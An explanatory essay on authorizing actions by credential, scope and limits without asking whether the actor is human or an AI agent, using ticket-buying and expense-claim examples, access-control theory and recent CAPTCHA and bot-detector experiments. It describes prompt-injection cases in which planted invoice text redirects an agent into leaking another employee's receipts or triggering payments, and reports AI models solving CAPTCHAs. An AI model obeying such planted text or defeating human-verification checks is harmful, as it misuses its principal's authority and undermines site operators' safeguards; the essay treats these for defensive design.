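# Authorization that ignores whether the actor is human or AI

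## What it means to authorize without asking whether the actor is human

In computer security, authorization determines what an actor may do on a system, such as read a file, move money, or buy a ticket. Many websites first check whether the visitor is a person or a machine, and block any that look like machines. This made rough sense when most automated visitors were scripts that sites had no reason to want, but it makes less sense now that people use software to browse and buy for them.

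In actor-neutral authorization, a system grants permission based on credential, scope and limits, regardless of whether a human or an AI presents the credential. The older practice, actor classification, uses a test, observed behaviour or the actor's own declaration to decide whether a request comes from a person or a machine.

What an actor may do, who is responsible for its actions, and whether people must be told they are dealing with an AI are separate questions, though people arguing about this often confuse them. A bank could ignore whether an actor is human or AI when deciding whether to allow a payment, but still record that information in its log and still have to tell customers whether a human or an AI is answering the phone.

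### The terms

The first step is authentication, which the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as proving possession and control of an account's "authenticators", such as a password or hardware key. Read literally, this definition allows anyone or anything holding the authenticators to pass, so at login an AI agent with its user's password is indistinguishable from the user. The glossary also lists "authentication intent", which requires the user to press a button or do something similar, as a countermeasure against malware. This comes closer to testing whether a human is present, but only at the moment of the press.

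NIST's *authorization* entry, in a separate glossary, lists more than a dozen definitions. One that goes back to 2015 covers privileges granted to "a user, program, or process", so programs have counted as subjects of authorization for at least a decade. According to the digital-identity glossary, a system typically decides "by evaluating a subject's attributes". Being human could be one of those attributes, so the definitions allow a system to check for it but don't require it to.

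A credential is data that a system accepts as proof of an identity, an attribute or a permission. Its scope is the list of actions and resources it permits. The standard example is the access token in OAuth, the framework behind the buttons that let one app use an account held with another. Under *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2024), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the app obtains a token with a scope and a lifetime instead of using the account owner's login. The owner is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose authority someone or something acts.

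An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or calling other software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), singles out agents' autonomous decision-making and the light human supervision they receive. Agents built on language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker redirects what the agent does by planting text in something it reads, such as a web page or an email.

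A detector is software that uses browser data or behaviour to infer whether an actor is human or automated. A false positive is a person it wrongly labels as automated.

### One ticket, two designs

Suppose Maria wants two seats at a concert. The sale opens at ten on Friday morning, when she will be in a meeting, so she tells an AI agent to buy the seats and spend no more than $200. Google used unattended ticket buying like this to illustrate its payment protocol, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

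In the detector design, the seller tries to keep machines out. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), an essay from a company that filters traffic for many websites, describes the information the seller has. Every visitor has to reveal an IP address and usually opens an encrypted session. The browser sends some optional details about itself, and the server records a few more, such as the local time of the request. The detector uses this information to guess whether the visitor is automated. If the guess is yes, the seller blocks the request or sets a puzzle. The seller doesn't learn who sent the agent, how many seats that person wants or whether they can pay, so it refuses Maria's agent and a scalper's script for the same reason. Its record of the refusal contains only an address, a browser fingerprint and a verdict. If the agent gets through on Maria's own login, the order history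 shows that Maria bought two seats but doesn't show that she used an agent.

Real sellers add stronger checks. Ticketmaster asks some buyers for a live selfie, and sometimes a government ID, to confirm that they are real people. A fan who declines while signing up for an artist presale loses access to the presale but can still shop in the general sale. A fan who declines or fails the check at sign-in cannot buy new tickets from that account. Ticketmaster also advises fans who want fewer of these checks to avoid using a VPN, a service that routes many people's traffic through shared addresses. This suggests that ordinary buyers can trigger the checks too. Fans pass the presale check only once, at sign-up, so it shows that a person was behind the account that day but not who or what clicks "buy" when the sale begins.

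In the credential design, Maria signs in on Thursday night and approves an access token for her agent that is valid only for this sale and expires by noon on Friday. She also signs a payment authorization. Under the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which Google announced in September 2025, this authorization consists of signed digital "mandates", each with an open and a closed stage. The open mandates limit the agent to the seats she wants, her $200 budget, and the card it may use. On Friday the agent presents the token, and the seller checks that the account is in good standing and that two more seats would keep it under the posted limit of, say, four. Once the agent and the seller have agreed on particular seats, the closed mandates fix the order and the exact amount to be paid. The seller receives the order mandate, and the card network and payment processor receive the payment mandate.

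This seller refuses a fifth seat whoever asks for it, and the signed mandates give the payment side grounds to refuse a $260 charge from the agent. The record holds the account, the token and the mandates, so if the wrong seats arrive, the order can be checked against them. That provides evidence for a dispute but doesn't settle who is responsible. The AP2 documentation lists six parties who might be responsible for a bad purchase, from the user to the card issuer. AP2 still distinguishes Maria from her agent, with separate flows for purchases made with and without a human present. Her absence changes what she must sign beforehand, but it doesn't determine whether the sale can happen.

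The designs come apart when other visitors turn up:

| Who turns up | Detector design: do they get seats? | Credential design: do they get seats? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria at her laptop | Usually | Yes, up to four |
| Maria on a VPN | Perhaps, after a challenge | Yes, up to four |
| Maria's agent | No, if the detector works | Yes, within her instructions and $200 |
| Maria's agent after a prompt injection | No, if the detector works | Yes, perhaps the wrong ones; the loss stops at $200 |
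| A scalper's script with one account | No, if the detector works | Yes, up to four |
| A scalper's script with 500 accounts | No, if the detector works | Yes, up to 2,000 |
| Hired people with 500 accounts | Yes, up to 2,000 | Yes, up to 2,000 |

The 500 accounts are the credential design's weak point. A per-account limit doesn't restrain anyone who can open accounts at will, and scalpers try to. Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company, says that Ticketmaster rejects 99.7% of the 25 million sign-up attempts it receives each day as bots or fake accounts, which still leaves about 75,000 accepted. That count comes from the company's own filters, so we can't tell from it how many of the rejected sign-ups came from people. According to the music site mxdwn, Ticketmaster promised in a letter to two US senators to limit users and brokers to one account each and to check this by Social Security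 number or another taxpayer ID. That check is meant to stop anyone from holding several accounts, but a broker could still use software to operate the one they have.

A seller also has to want to enforce the limit. The US Federal Trade Commission is suing Ticketmaster, alleging that it enabled scalpers and profited from illegal resale tactics. A judge ruled in September 2026 that the company must face the suit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*).

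Actor-neutral authorization is also weak against heavy load. In October 2026 more than 90,000 users entered the online queue for an extra Garth Brooks matinee in Kansas City. Brooks's team said most were bots. Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026) describes how the automated traffic held seats across the floor and lower bowl until the ticketing company and the venue shut down the sale. Brooks then canceled the show, as Bradley (2026) also reported in *3rd Garth Brooks show in Kansas City canceled as 'bots' flood queue*. A limit applied at checkout comes too late to stop bots from holding seats. A cap on how many seats one account may hold, and for how long, would apply sooner and still be actor-neutral, but it too depends on accounts being scarce.

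The US BOTS Act of 2016 is closer to the credential design than its name suggests. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices* section on tickets, forbids "any person" to circumvent controls that a seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits or the order of sale. National Law Review's *The FTC BOTS Act* says someone who buys by hand through multiple accounts may also break it. But the Act can also protect a detector if the seller uses it to enforce those limits or that order, so it is unclear whether an agent that respects the limit but evades the detector breaks the law.

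### Five jobs for one test

Sites keep testing whether a visitor is a human or a machine as a proxy for several other questions. The reasons Cloudflare lists for sorting visitors include attacks, ordinary overload, data extraction, ad fraud, fake accounts and automated actions on a user's behalf. Together with the questions of blame and candour, these reasons give the test five purposes.

1. Limiting load and abuse. A server built for 100 requests a second that receives 200 has to drop some. What matters here is volume and cost, and being a machine is a rough sign of both.

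2. Protecting accounts. Ticketmaster runs its identity check when some customers sign in, and again when somebody asks to remove a phone number. The seller needs to know whether this is the account holder. A thief is human too, so a bare test for humanity would not help; matching a selfie to an ID might.

3. Enforcing one-per-person rules. The singer RAYE's presale for the Royal Albert Hall drew 1.8 million registrations for a hall of about 5,000, and by her account scalpers' AI bots had flooded it, Hypebot reports. The rule needs a count of distinct people, and of the five jobs this one has the strongest claim to some proof of personhood.

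4. Assigning responsibility. When something goes wrong, someone must answer for it. Lane (2026), in *Forcing People to Prove They Are Robots*, argues that "is this a human" was always a stand-in for "is this accountable", and that it now fails in both directions: it blocks a developer who works through an AI agent, and it does not stop anyone willing to pay for a puzzle-solving service.

5. Telling people what they are dealing with. Here the question runs the other way. A person in a conversation wants to know whether the other party is an AI, and no quota, token or spending cap can answer that.

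Actor-neutral authorization provides direct substitutes for much of the first two jobs and part of the fourth. It handles the third only with outside help and does not address the fifth.

### Cloudflare's case, and the rival positions

Cloudflare sells bot management, yet its April 2026 essay argues partly against its industry's usual question of whether a visitor is human. Its central claim is that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". Ticketing supports this claim. Chambers (2026), in a ticketing consultant's column titled *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)*, lists sellers that have launched services inside AI assistants: SeatGeek in ChatGPT in March 2026, StubHub on Claude in April, and Ticketmaster with Google's Gemini in August. Most of these services help people find events but don't buy the tickets. Even so, Ticketmaster now welcomes one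 kind of software while blocking, by Live Nation's count, 566 million bot attacks a day.

Cloudflare argues that sites should judge visitors by their behaviour. A server receives only a request, and the signals it can collect about the sender are imprecise because it doesn't control the visitor's device. Even an accurate human-or-AI label would not settle much, because a site operator needs to know whether a request is part of an attack, whether a crawler's load is in proportion to the visitors it sends back, or whether someone is gaming the ads. Large operators such as search engines can sign their requests and accept being identifiable in return for reliable access. People and their assistants make few requests each and have good reason to stay anonymous, so for them Cloudflare favours anonymous credentials, which let a visitor prove good conduct without revealing identity.

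The same essay says that the ability to detect automation "remains critical". This can be consistent with ignoring whether the actor is human, because an operator can treat automation as one clue to an attack without refusing requests just because they are automated. But the essay also says sites should know a visitor's "intent", which the request does not contain. In practice, a site would infer intent from much the same signals that detectors already use, with the same errors.

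Cloudflare goes further and sees no meaningful difference between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and the human who would have booked them by hand. That seems right for Maria's two seats, but it is less convincing for a whole sale, because software can wait in forty queues at once for very little money and Maria cannot. The site can set limits on each principal, but only if it can identify them. Ticket sellers already have accounts for this, but a newspaper that lets strangers read three articles a month does not, and Cloudflare warns that such sites may start to require a login for everything if today's defences fail.

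Lane would stop labeling actors as human or AI, ask whose agent each one is, and issue keys with low quotas and hard spending caps. This is already close to normal for software services. At 25 of the 36 providers Lane examined, a human logs in once to create a credential and programs do the rest.

A second camp would record the label but not use it to decide access. Booth and colleagues come close to this by proposing to log each agent's actions and link them to a user, though they would also let access depend on the agent's identity. Their draft leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which is what Maria's agent is to a ticket seller. The draft is also some way from being a standard. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), has a summary of comments, and NIST is still asking for more.

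Live Nation would keep detecting automation, and wants Congress to extend the BOTS Act to "all forms of automated ticket harvesting", which would make automation itself the offence. The remaining position is to require proof of personhood. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World, which issues biometric proof that the holder is human, launched such tools for banks in October 2026 and also offers verification for AI agents.

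## What access-control theory says about the human-or-AI label

Cloudflare, Lane and Live Nation disagree about whether "human or AI" should be a factor in access decisions. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of such decisions between the 1970s and the early 2000s, first for shared mainframes and then for networks. Although they weren't writing about AI agents, they had to deal with software acting on someone's authority from the start, because people can reach a computer's files only through a program.

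### Checking the ticket instead of the holder

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) compares each protected file to a room with a guard at the door. The guard can check each visitor's name against a list of permitted users, or he can check that the visitor carries an unforgeable ticket matching the one he expects. Neither method requires him to know whether the visitor is human or AI, and with tickets he doesn't even need to know who the visitor is. A modern bearer token is a ticket in this sense because it works for anyone who holds it.

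Checking only tickets makes accountability harder. The guard can't determine how a visitor got the ticket, so responsibility can be "difficult to pinpoint", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it. They addressed this by making the principal, usually expected to represent a person, accountable for whatever running programs do with its permissions. Their theory doesn't depend on what kind of actor makes a request, but it does require somebody to answer for it.

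Two of their design principles bear on detectors. Least privilege gives "every program and every user" the smallest set of permissions that will do the job, so it applies one rule to both. Fail-safe defaults means that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. A mistake in such a system usually keeps someone out, and people soon notice. A detector that blocks whatever looks automated and admits the rest grants access by default, which is riskier because a mistake usually lets someone in, perhaps without anybody noticing.

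Networks made the holder's nature even harder to see. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, start from the fact that only a channel, such as a wire, a network connection or an encryption key, can make a statement directly to a computer. There is no direct path from a person to a program. The server has to work out whose statement it has received, and for this they use a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A makes a statement, we can treat B as having made it. Maria's ticket purchase then goes like this:

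1. A message arrives, signed with key K, asking for two seats.
2. A certificate from an authority the seller trusts shows that K speaks for Maria.
3. So the seller can treat Maria as having asked for two seats.
4. Maria's name is on the list of permitted buyers, so the seller grants the request.

No step depends on whether Maria or her software used the key. In their companion paper, *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues put users and machines in one category of principal and saw "no formal reason" to treat channels differently from either.

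The theory still allows "human" to be a group like any other, with a trusted authority certifying its members. However, Lampson and colleagues note that individual membership certificates can prove that someone belongs to a group but not that someone doesn't. A site could therefore enforce "humans only" by requiring a certificate of humanity, if a reliable authority issued them. Requiring AI agents to carry certificates wouldn't enforce "no AI agents", because an unwelcome agent would not show its certificate, so the site would still need a detector for that rule.

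### What an agent may do for someone else

An agent can act for a person by impersonation or by delegation. An agent that impersonates a person uses that person's own credential, and the record names only the person. In delegation, the agent acts under the person's authority and the record names both. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) want delegation to replace impersonation, because impersonation leaves gaps in accountability.

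Lampson and colleagues already had a notation for delegation, in which "B for A" means B acting on behalf of A. Both sides have to consent, because B adds its own authority to A's. In their system, the delegation lapsed after about 30 minutes unless A renewed it.

How much should "the agent for Maria" be able to do? A cautious rule is to take the intersection of four sets:

allowed = P ∩ A ∩ S ∩ C

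Here P is the principal's rights, A is the agent's own rights, S is the token's scope, and C is what current policy permits. The intersection, written ∩, contains only what appears in every set.

Suppose Maria manages a small team at a company that runs one expense agent for the whole staff. Her token's coarse scope covers claims, advances and receipts without specifying whose. The company has frozen cash advances until January.

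| Action | Maria (P) | Agent (A) | Token (S) | Policy (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Maria's receipts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Submit Maria's claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Approve her team's claims | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Change her bank details | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read Omar's receipts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Request a cash advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

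Each set blocks one action that the other three would let through. A human assistant with the same four sets would end up with the same two permissions.

The agent might pass part of the job to a second agent that only reads receipts. Intersecting the first agent's permissions with this smaller scope leaves the second agent with one permission. This narrowing of authority as it passes from one actor to the next is called attenuation. Under the rule, authority can never grow along the chain.

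The intersection rule is a policy choice, though. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation "is a matter of policy or convention", and they describe several designs. A delegate might get all of the user's rights, or some of them, or the decision might depend on who both parties are. A file server might refuse a workstation known to be malicious even when the user has every right to the file. It might also let a machine read a file that the user may run but not read, because the machine is trusted not to show her the contents. The delegate can then do more than the user, which the intersection rule would forbid. For expenses, the intersection seems the right policy, since the agent doesn't need to see more than Maria can to file her claim.

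### The confused deputy

Suppose the employer forgets to check P. The agent can then read Omar's receipts, because its own rights, the token and the policy all permit it. Someone has planted a line in a hotel invoice telling the agent to attach Omar's receipts to Maria's claim. The agent does so, and the claim now contains documents that Maria could not have opened herself. The agent had authority from both the employer and Maria, and it used the employer's authority for what it took to be Maria's task.

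The security term "confused deputy" comes from a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) places the events in 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let a compiler write to the compiler's own directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

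Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in that directory.

Checking every request against the user's rights would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, because users had no right to change them. The expense agent has the same problem if it keeps an activity log that Maria can't edit. It has to use Maria's authority to read receipts and its own to write the log, and it has to indicate which it is using. Tymshare added a command that let programs switch between two authorities, but later found that some programs needed more than two.

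Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it by typing its name.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro criticize ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They also answer the old objection that capabilities can't be revoked. Alice can give Bob a go-between that forwards his requests, and keep the ability to turn it off. Turning it off cuts off Bob and anyone he passed it to. This is useful for agents that delegate their work.

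AI agents create many more opportunities for the confused-deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a typical case. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The credential is valid, so the payment service pays. Semgrep, a security company, expects such deputies to multiply "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

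Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities can't prevent every confused-deputy attack. Capabilities stop an attacker who names a resource he has no right to, but not every attack in which he influences the deputy's choice without naming anything. For example, a planted line of text might get the expense agent to charge Maria's trip to the wrong project when she is entitled to charge to either. Capabilities would stop every attack if programs followed certain restrictions, but Rajani and colleagues say these would make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

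Their alternative is to track where each piece of data came from and refuse sensitive actions that depend on an outsider's data. I suspect this is harder with a language model than with ordinary code, since anything the model has read can affect anything it writes. A strict tracker might flag every action the agent takes after opening the invoice. Experiments are needed to measure how often planted text succeeds in practice.

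### When the label is redundant

The theory so far shows that a system can do without the label. Whether it should depends on whether the label carries any information about risk that the system doesn't already have. Let x stand for an actor's scope, limits and past behaviour. The label is redundant if, for every x that turns up,

Pr(harm | x, human) = Pr(harm | x, AI)

In words, among actors with the same scope, limits and record, AIs cause harm exactly as often as humans do. Where harms differ in size, the comparison should use expected loss instead of the probability of harm.

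AI agents don't have to be as safe as people overall for this to hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of established accounts and 20% of new accounts cause a loss, whoever runs them. If 90% of human-run accounts are established but only 10% of AI-run accounts are, the overall loss rates are 2.9% for people and 18.1% for AI agents. A seller who looked only at these totals would think AI agents were about six times as risky, and would block established AI-run accounts that are as safe as established human-run ones. Once the seller knows whether an account is new or established, knowing whether a human or an AI runs it doesn't help predict a loss.

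The condition is also stricter than a site needs. Suppose a site tolerates a 5% risk, and for some x the risk is 1% for people and 3% for AI agents. The label is informative in that case, but it doesn't change the decision because both risks are below 5%.

We can't determine from theory whether the condition holds. That would require loss records for people and AI agents who had the same scopes, limits and histories, and the classic texts contain nothing like that. We also can't determine from theory how accurately a site can apply the label, which matters because an inaccurate label may be worthless even where an accurate one would help.

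### Faster, copied and redirected

The best reason to doubt the condition is that AI agents differ from people in ways that scope doesn't capture. They act faster, their owners can copy them, and planted text can redirect them.

Saltzer and Schroeder used four-letter passwords to show why an attacker's speed matters. A typist who tried one every five seconds would need 26 days of nonstop typing to try all 456,976, whereas a computer that tried a million a second would need less than half a second. The password therefore protects the account against the typist but not the computer. Asking whether the guesser is human would be a poor fix, because a person can run a program. A limit of ten guesses a day works better, since anyone would then need about 125 years to try every password.

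Copying is harder, because the intersection rule doesn't deal with quantities. Suppose Maria's agent may spend $500 on travel and starts five copies of itself, each with the same permission. Intersecting a permission with itself changes nothing, so each copy passes the check and together they can spend $2,500. The system has to count all five copies' spending against a single $500 budget for Maria. A budget per principal only helps if principals are scarce, as the scalper with 500 accounts showed. Access lists also work less well with copies. Miller and colleagues say these lists suit subjects that an administrator can enumerate, "such as humans". Capability systems, by contrast, let programs create new subjects all the time.

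People are also vulnerable to redirection, since employees pay fake invoices too, but the same planted text may work on every copy of a model. Suppose 1,000 actors each have a 1% chance of falling for a fake invoice. If they fail independently, about ten will pay it. If they all run the same model and fail together, there is a 99% chance that none will pay and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, so the redundancy condition, which compares averages, would not distinguish them. The difference would matter a great deal to an employer that could absorb ten bad payments but not a thousand.

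Past behaviour is also hard to compare. Maria's record at work is evidence about how she will act, but an agent's record is weaker evidence if its operator has since replaced the model. Surapani and colleagues list a change of model or prompt among the events that should trigger revocation of an agent's credentials. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system in which a long-lived AI keeps one identity while its credentials and the software running it change. That helps to establish who did what in the past, but it doesn't make past conduct a good guide to what a new model will do. A fair comparison would have to include the software version in x, and people have no equivalent.

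### Limits that bind everyone

The reply to all this is that a system can limit the damage directly. If an actor can take at most r actions a day, each worth at most v, and someone reviews and can still reverse them within t days, the unrecovered loss can't exceed

r × v × t

With limits of five claims a day and $100 per claim, and a review every two days, the employer can lose at most $1,000 between reviews. This limit is the same for a careless employee, a dishonest one and a redirected agent. If the employer can accept that loss, it doesn't need to know which of them it is dealing with, or even whether the redundancy condition holds. I find this the most persuasive part of the case for ignoring the label, because it doesn't require AI agents to be trustworthy.

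A per-employee limit protects the company less well when many agents fail at once. If 1,000 employees each have an agent and one piece of text redirects them all, the company could lose up to $1 million. It could also cap total payouts across all staff, again without distinguishing humans from AI, but once false claims used up the cap, honest claims would be delayed too.

Sometimes no single limit suits both people and AI agents. If people need a limit of at least *h* to do their work, and agents are safe only up to a limit of *a*, a common limit exists only when *h* is no greater than *a*. For example, if an employer trusts agents with $100 a claim and a salesperson has to claim a $900 flight, no common limit works, because a cap low enough for the agents would make the system useless to the sales staff.

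Permissions that are safe for human staff can also be unsafe for an AI agent. A company may let its support staff open any customer record because nobody can open more than about 100 a day. An agent with the same permissions could copy 40,000 overnight. A cap of 100 a day would prevent this and barely affect the staff, but it would also block an agent whose job is to check all 40,000 records for errors.

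A company in this position can set one limit for people and another for AI agents, which again requires labeling each actor as human or AI. Or it can offer a higher limit to anyone who supplies more evidence. Maria's agent could file the $900 claim if Maria confirmed it with a hardware key. The system wouldn't have to determine whether a human or an AI filed the claim, but a person would have to be available. Surapani and colleagues suggest a similar scheme in which the requirements depend on the action rather than the actor. It uses narrow tokens for low-risk reading, checks at the server for riskier operations, and fresh approval from the owner for payments and deletions. They also warn that people who get too many approval requests begin to approve them mechanically.

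Limits on rate, value and reversibility protect information least. Nobody can reverse a leak of salary data, and Saltzer and Schroeder found that controls on information after its release were rare and incomplete. Combining pieces of information that are harmless separately can also cause harm. An assistant authorized to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of them discloses. A human assistant could do this too, but combining sources is what people use AI agents for. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations among the main remaining gaps. This is where I would most expect the human-or-AI label to be informative.

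### Whether AI agents need their own permission model

Some companies think AI agents need their own rules. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) argues that agents fail differently from older automation because their behaviour isn't deterministic. InfoQ's *AI Agent Identity and Permission Challenges* (2026) says that agents fit neither the controls built for human users nor those built for backend services. It describes a design at Uber that tracks the original user, the agents involved and the scope of access as agents hand work to one another.

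Auth0 wants agents to have a separate type within the same permission hierarchy as users, with permissions bound to tasks instead of copied from a user's role. It sells an authorization product built on an engine that works this way, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this design. Even so, much of the design is sound, and much of it is old. Recording the agent separately from the user is "B for A" from 1992. Binding permissions to a task is least privilege from 1975, which also applied to users. Auth0 also argues that when nobody can rely on an automation's code to behave predictably, the scope of its credential is one of the few constraints left. I agree, but people are unpredictable too, so this is a reason to scope credentials tightly for both humans and AI.

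The new element is the type, and its effect depends on how a system uses it. Recording the type in a log helps investigators. Using it as a starting template for access saves administrators work, since most agents need less access than most employees. The type becomes a human-or-AI test only when a system refuses an agent something that it would grant a person with the same scope, limits and record. Somebody should then have to show that the redundancy condition fails for that action.

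Such a test would also depend on agents honestly declaring what they are, at least when a site can't register them itself, such as Maria's agent at the ticket seller.

A system can require the human-or-AI label without using it to decide access. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls for explicit delegation and for transparent identification of agents as AI, and a system could do both while applying the same limits to everyone. Wang and colleagues give people and long-lived AI systems equal standing as identities and record whether each is a person or an AI, but they leave permissions to other systems and say that equal standing doesn't imply equal authority.

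AI agents need their own identities, and usually narrower scopes than the people they work for. The case for separate access rules for AI and humans is much weaker. It holds where no single limit works for both, or where limits can't describe the harm.

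## Experiments on telling AI agents from people

A site that wants different limits for people and AI agents has to tell them apart, even when an agent such as Maria's doesn't declare itself. The site could give visitors a challenge that people pass and software fails, or run a detector in the background. Between December 2025 and November 2026, researchers tested both methods on AI models and agents.

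### CAPTCHAs

The best-known challenge is the CAPTCHA, a "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Luis von Ahn and colleagues introduced it in a 2003 paper subtitled "Using hard AI problems for security". A CAPTCHA works only as long as the problem it poses stays hard for AI. Early versions used distorted text. Later ones have visitors pick out matching pictures, drag a slider into place or click icons in a given order.

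Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Each model saw the page, chose an action such as a click or drag, saw the result, and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of moves or time. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average and the weakest model, Qwen-Max, solved 9%. Distorted text no longer stops the leading models. Four of them scored 100% on it, and Grok 4 scored 98%. Opus did worst at clicking icons in the right order, scoring 56%, but no other model scored above a third on that task.

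Song and colleagues then made the test harder by cluttering the page with distractions, making the puzzles more difficult, or checking how the model reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page (ten kinds) | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Cluttered page (ten kinds) | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder puzzles (five kinds) | 62% | 24% | 37% |
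| Solving process also checked (eight kinds) | 24% | 45% | 26% |

Checking the process had the largest effect on Opus, which had scored 88% on the same eight kinds of puzzle when only the answer counted. But a check on how somebody drags a slider is a small behavioural detector, so this result is better evidence for detectors than for puzzles. Song and colleagues also wrote the checks themselves and didn't try to reproduce the full systems that commercial services run.

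An earlier test found lower success rates. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, gave 378 puzzles of 18 kinds to seven models, counting GPT-5.1 twice because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. On the first attempt the models solved 42% on average, or 43% with more carefully written instructions. They solved more than 40% of the puzzles in eleven kinds, mostly about recognising things, but less than 20% in six others, including counting dice and clicking icons in order.

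At least when these models were tested, designers could still make puzzles that defeated AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt an easy puzzle about picking out an animal so that it required exact positions and some counting, and the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero. But exact clicking and counting are also harder for people with poor eyesight or unsteady hands.

A puzzle that stops 60% of attempts may sound useful, but sites usually allow several attempts, because people make mistakes too. If a solver succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

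1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a solver that succeeds 40% of the time has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% chance of getting through within three attempts. A solver that succeeds 20% of the time has a 48.8% chance.

Allowing more attempts narrows the gap between AI and people. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite measurements of paid human solvers, who get 80–90% right the first time. At 85%, a person would pass 99.7% of the time within three attempts. The person's lead over the AI solver with a 40% success rate is 45 percentage points with one attempt but 21 with three. A site that allowed only one attempt would keep the larger gap but turn away 15% of people.

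The 78.4% figure assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose a model scores 40% because it always solves two of five kinds of puzzle and never solves the other three. If the site sets the same kind after each failure, two more attempts don't help and the model stays at 40%. If the site picks the kind at random each time, the 78.4% figure holds.

Paying people to solve the puzzles, the loophole that Lane pointed out, costs roughly 0.5 to 2 US cents a puzzle, according to measurements cited by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. They estimated that GPT-5 could solve the easier kinds for less than 10 cents each, so using AI may have been more expensive than paying people in late 2025.

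Developers have released stronger models since both tests, so these success rates probably understate what AI can do now. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a model built to operate graphical interfaces, which solved 54.5% of a set of 319 puzzles of 15 kinds. Every model compared on that set still made errors on puzzles that require imagining a scene from another angle. On another CAPTCHA test, the version with 9 billion parameters scored within 1.8 points of the version with 27 billion, which suggests that solving these puzzles doesn't take a very large model.

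*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a reverse CAPTCHA for sites that welcome AI agents but want to keep out simple scripts. A script can repeat a request at almost no cost, but an agent's owner pays for the model's computation. The challenge is a long passage with a question about it. Eight language models got 96.5% right, using about 1,650 tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge) per challenge. People can read too, so passing doesn't show that a visitor is an AI. The challenge mainly adds a small cost to each request, and a site could charge everyone a similar amount without asking whether they are human or AI.

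### Detectors in the laboratory

A detector runs without interrupting the visitor. A script on the page records browser details such as screen size, fonts and time zone, along with the visitor's actions on the page. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, then assigns the visit to a category such as "human".

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website for telling AI agents from people and sent seven agents to it. Five were commercial: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source. Each agent made 1,000 runs, split among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

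The classifier had to label each run as human or name the agent behind it. Its F1 score, which is 1 at best, falls both when it misses members of a category and when it wrongly includes others. With browser data alone it scored 0.82, partly because three of the agents could look identical in that data. With behaviour alone it scored 0.999, and with both it scored 1 on the runs held back for testing. People typed more slowly and much less evenly than any of the agents.

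When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 for behaviour alone, and to between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser data added. Some of those errors may have been one agent mistaken for another, which wouldn't matter to a site that only needs to tell agents from people. Accuracy levelled off after about a minute with both kinds of data, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most of the agents had finished a task within three minutes, so a site that waited for the most accurate result might not get it until after an agent had made a purchase.

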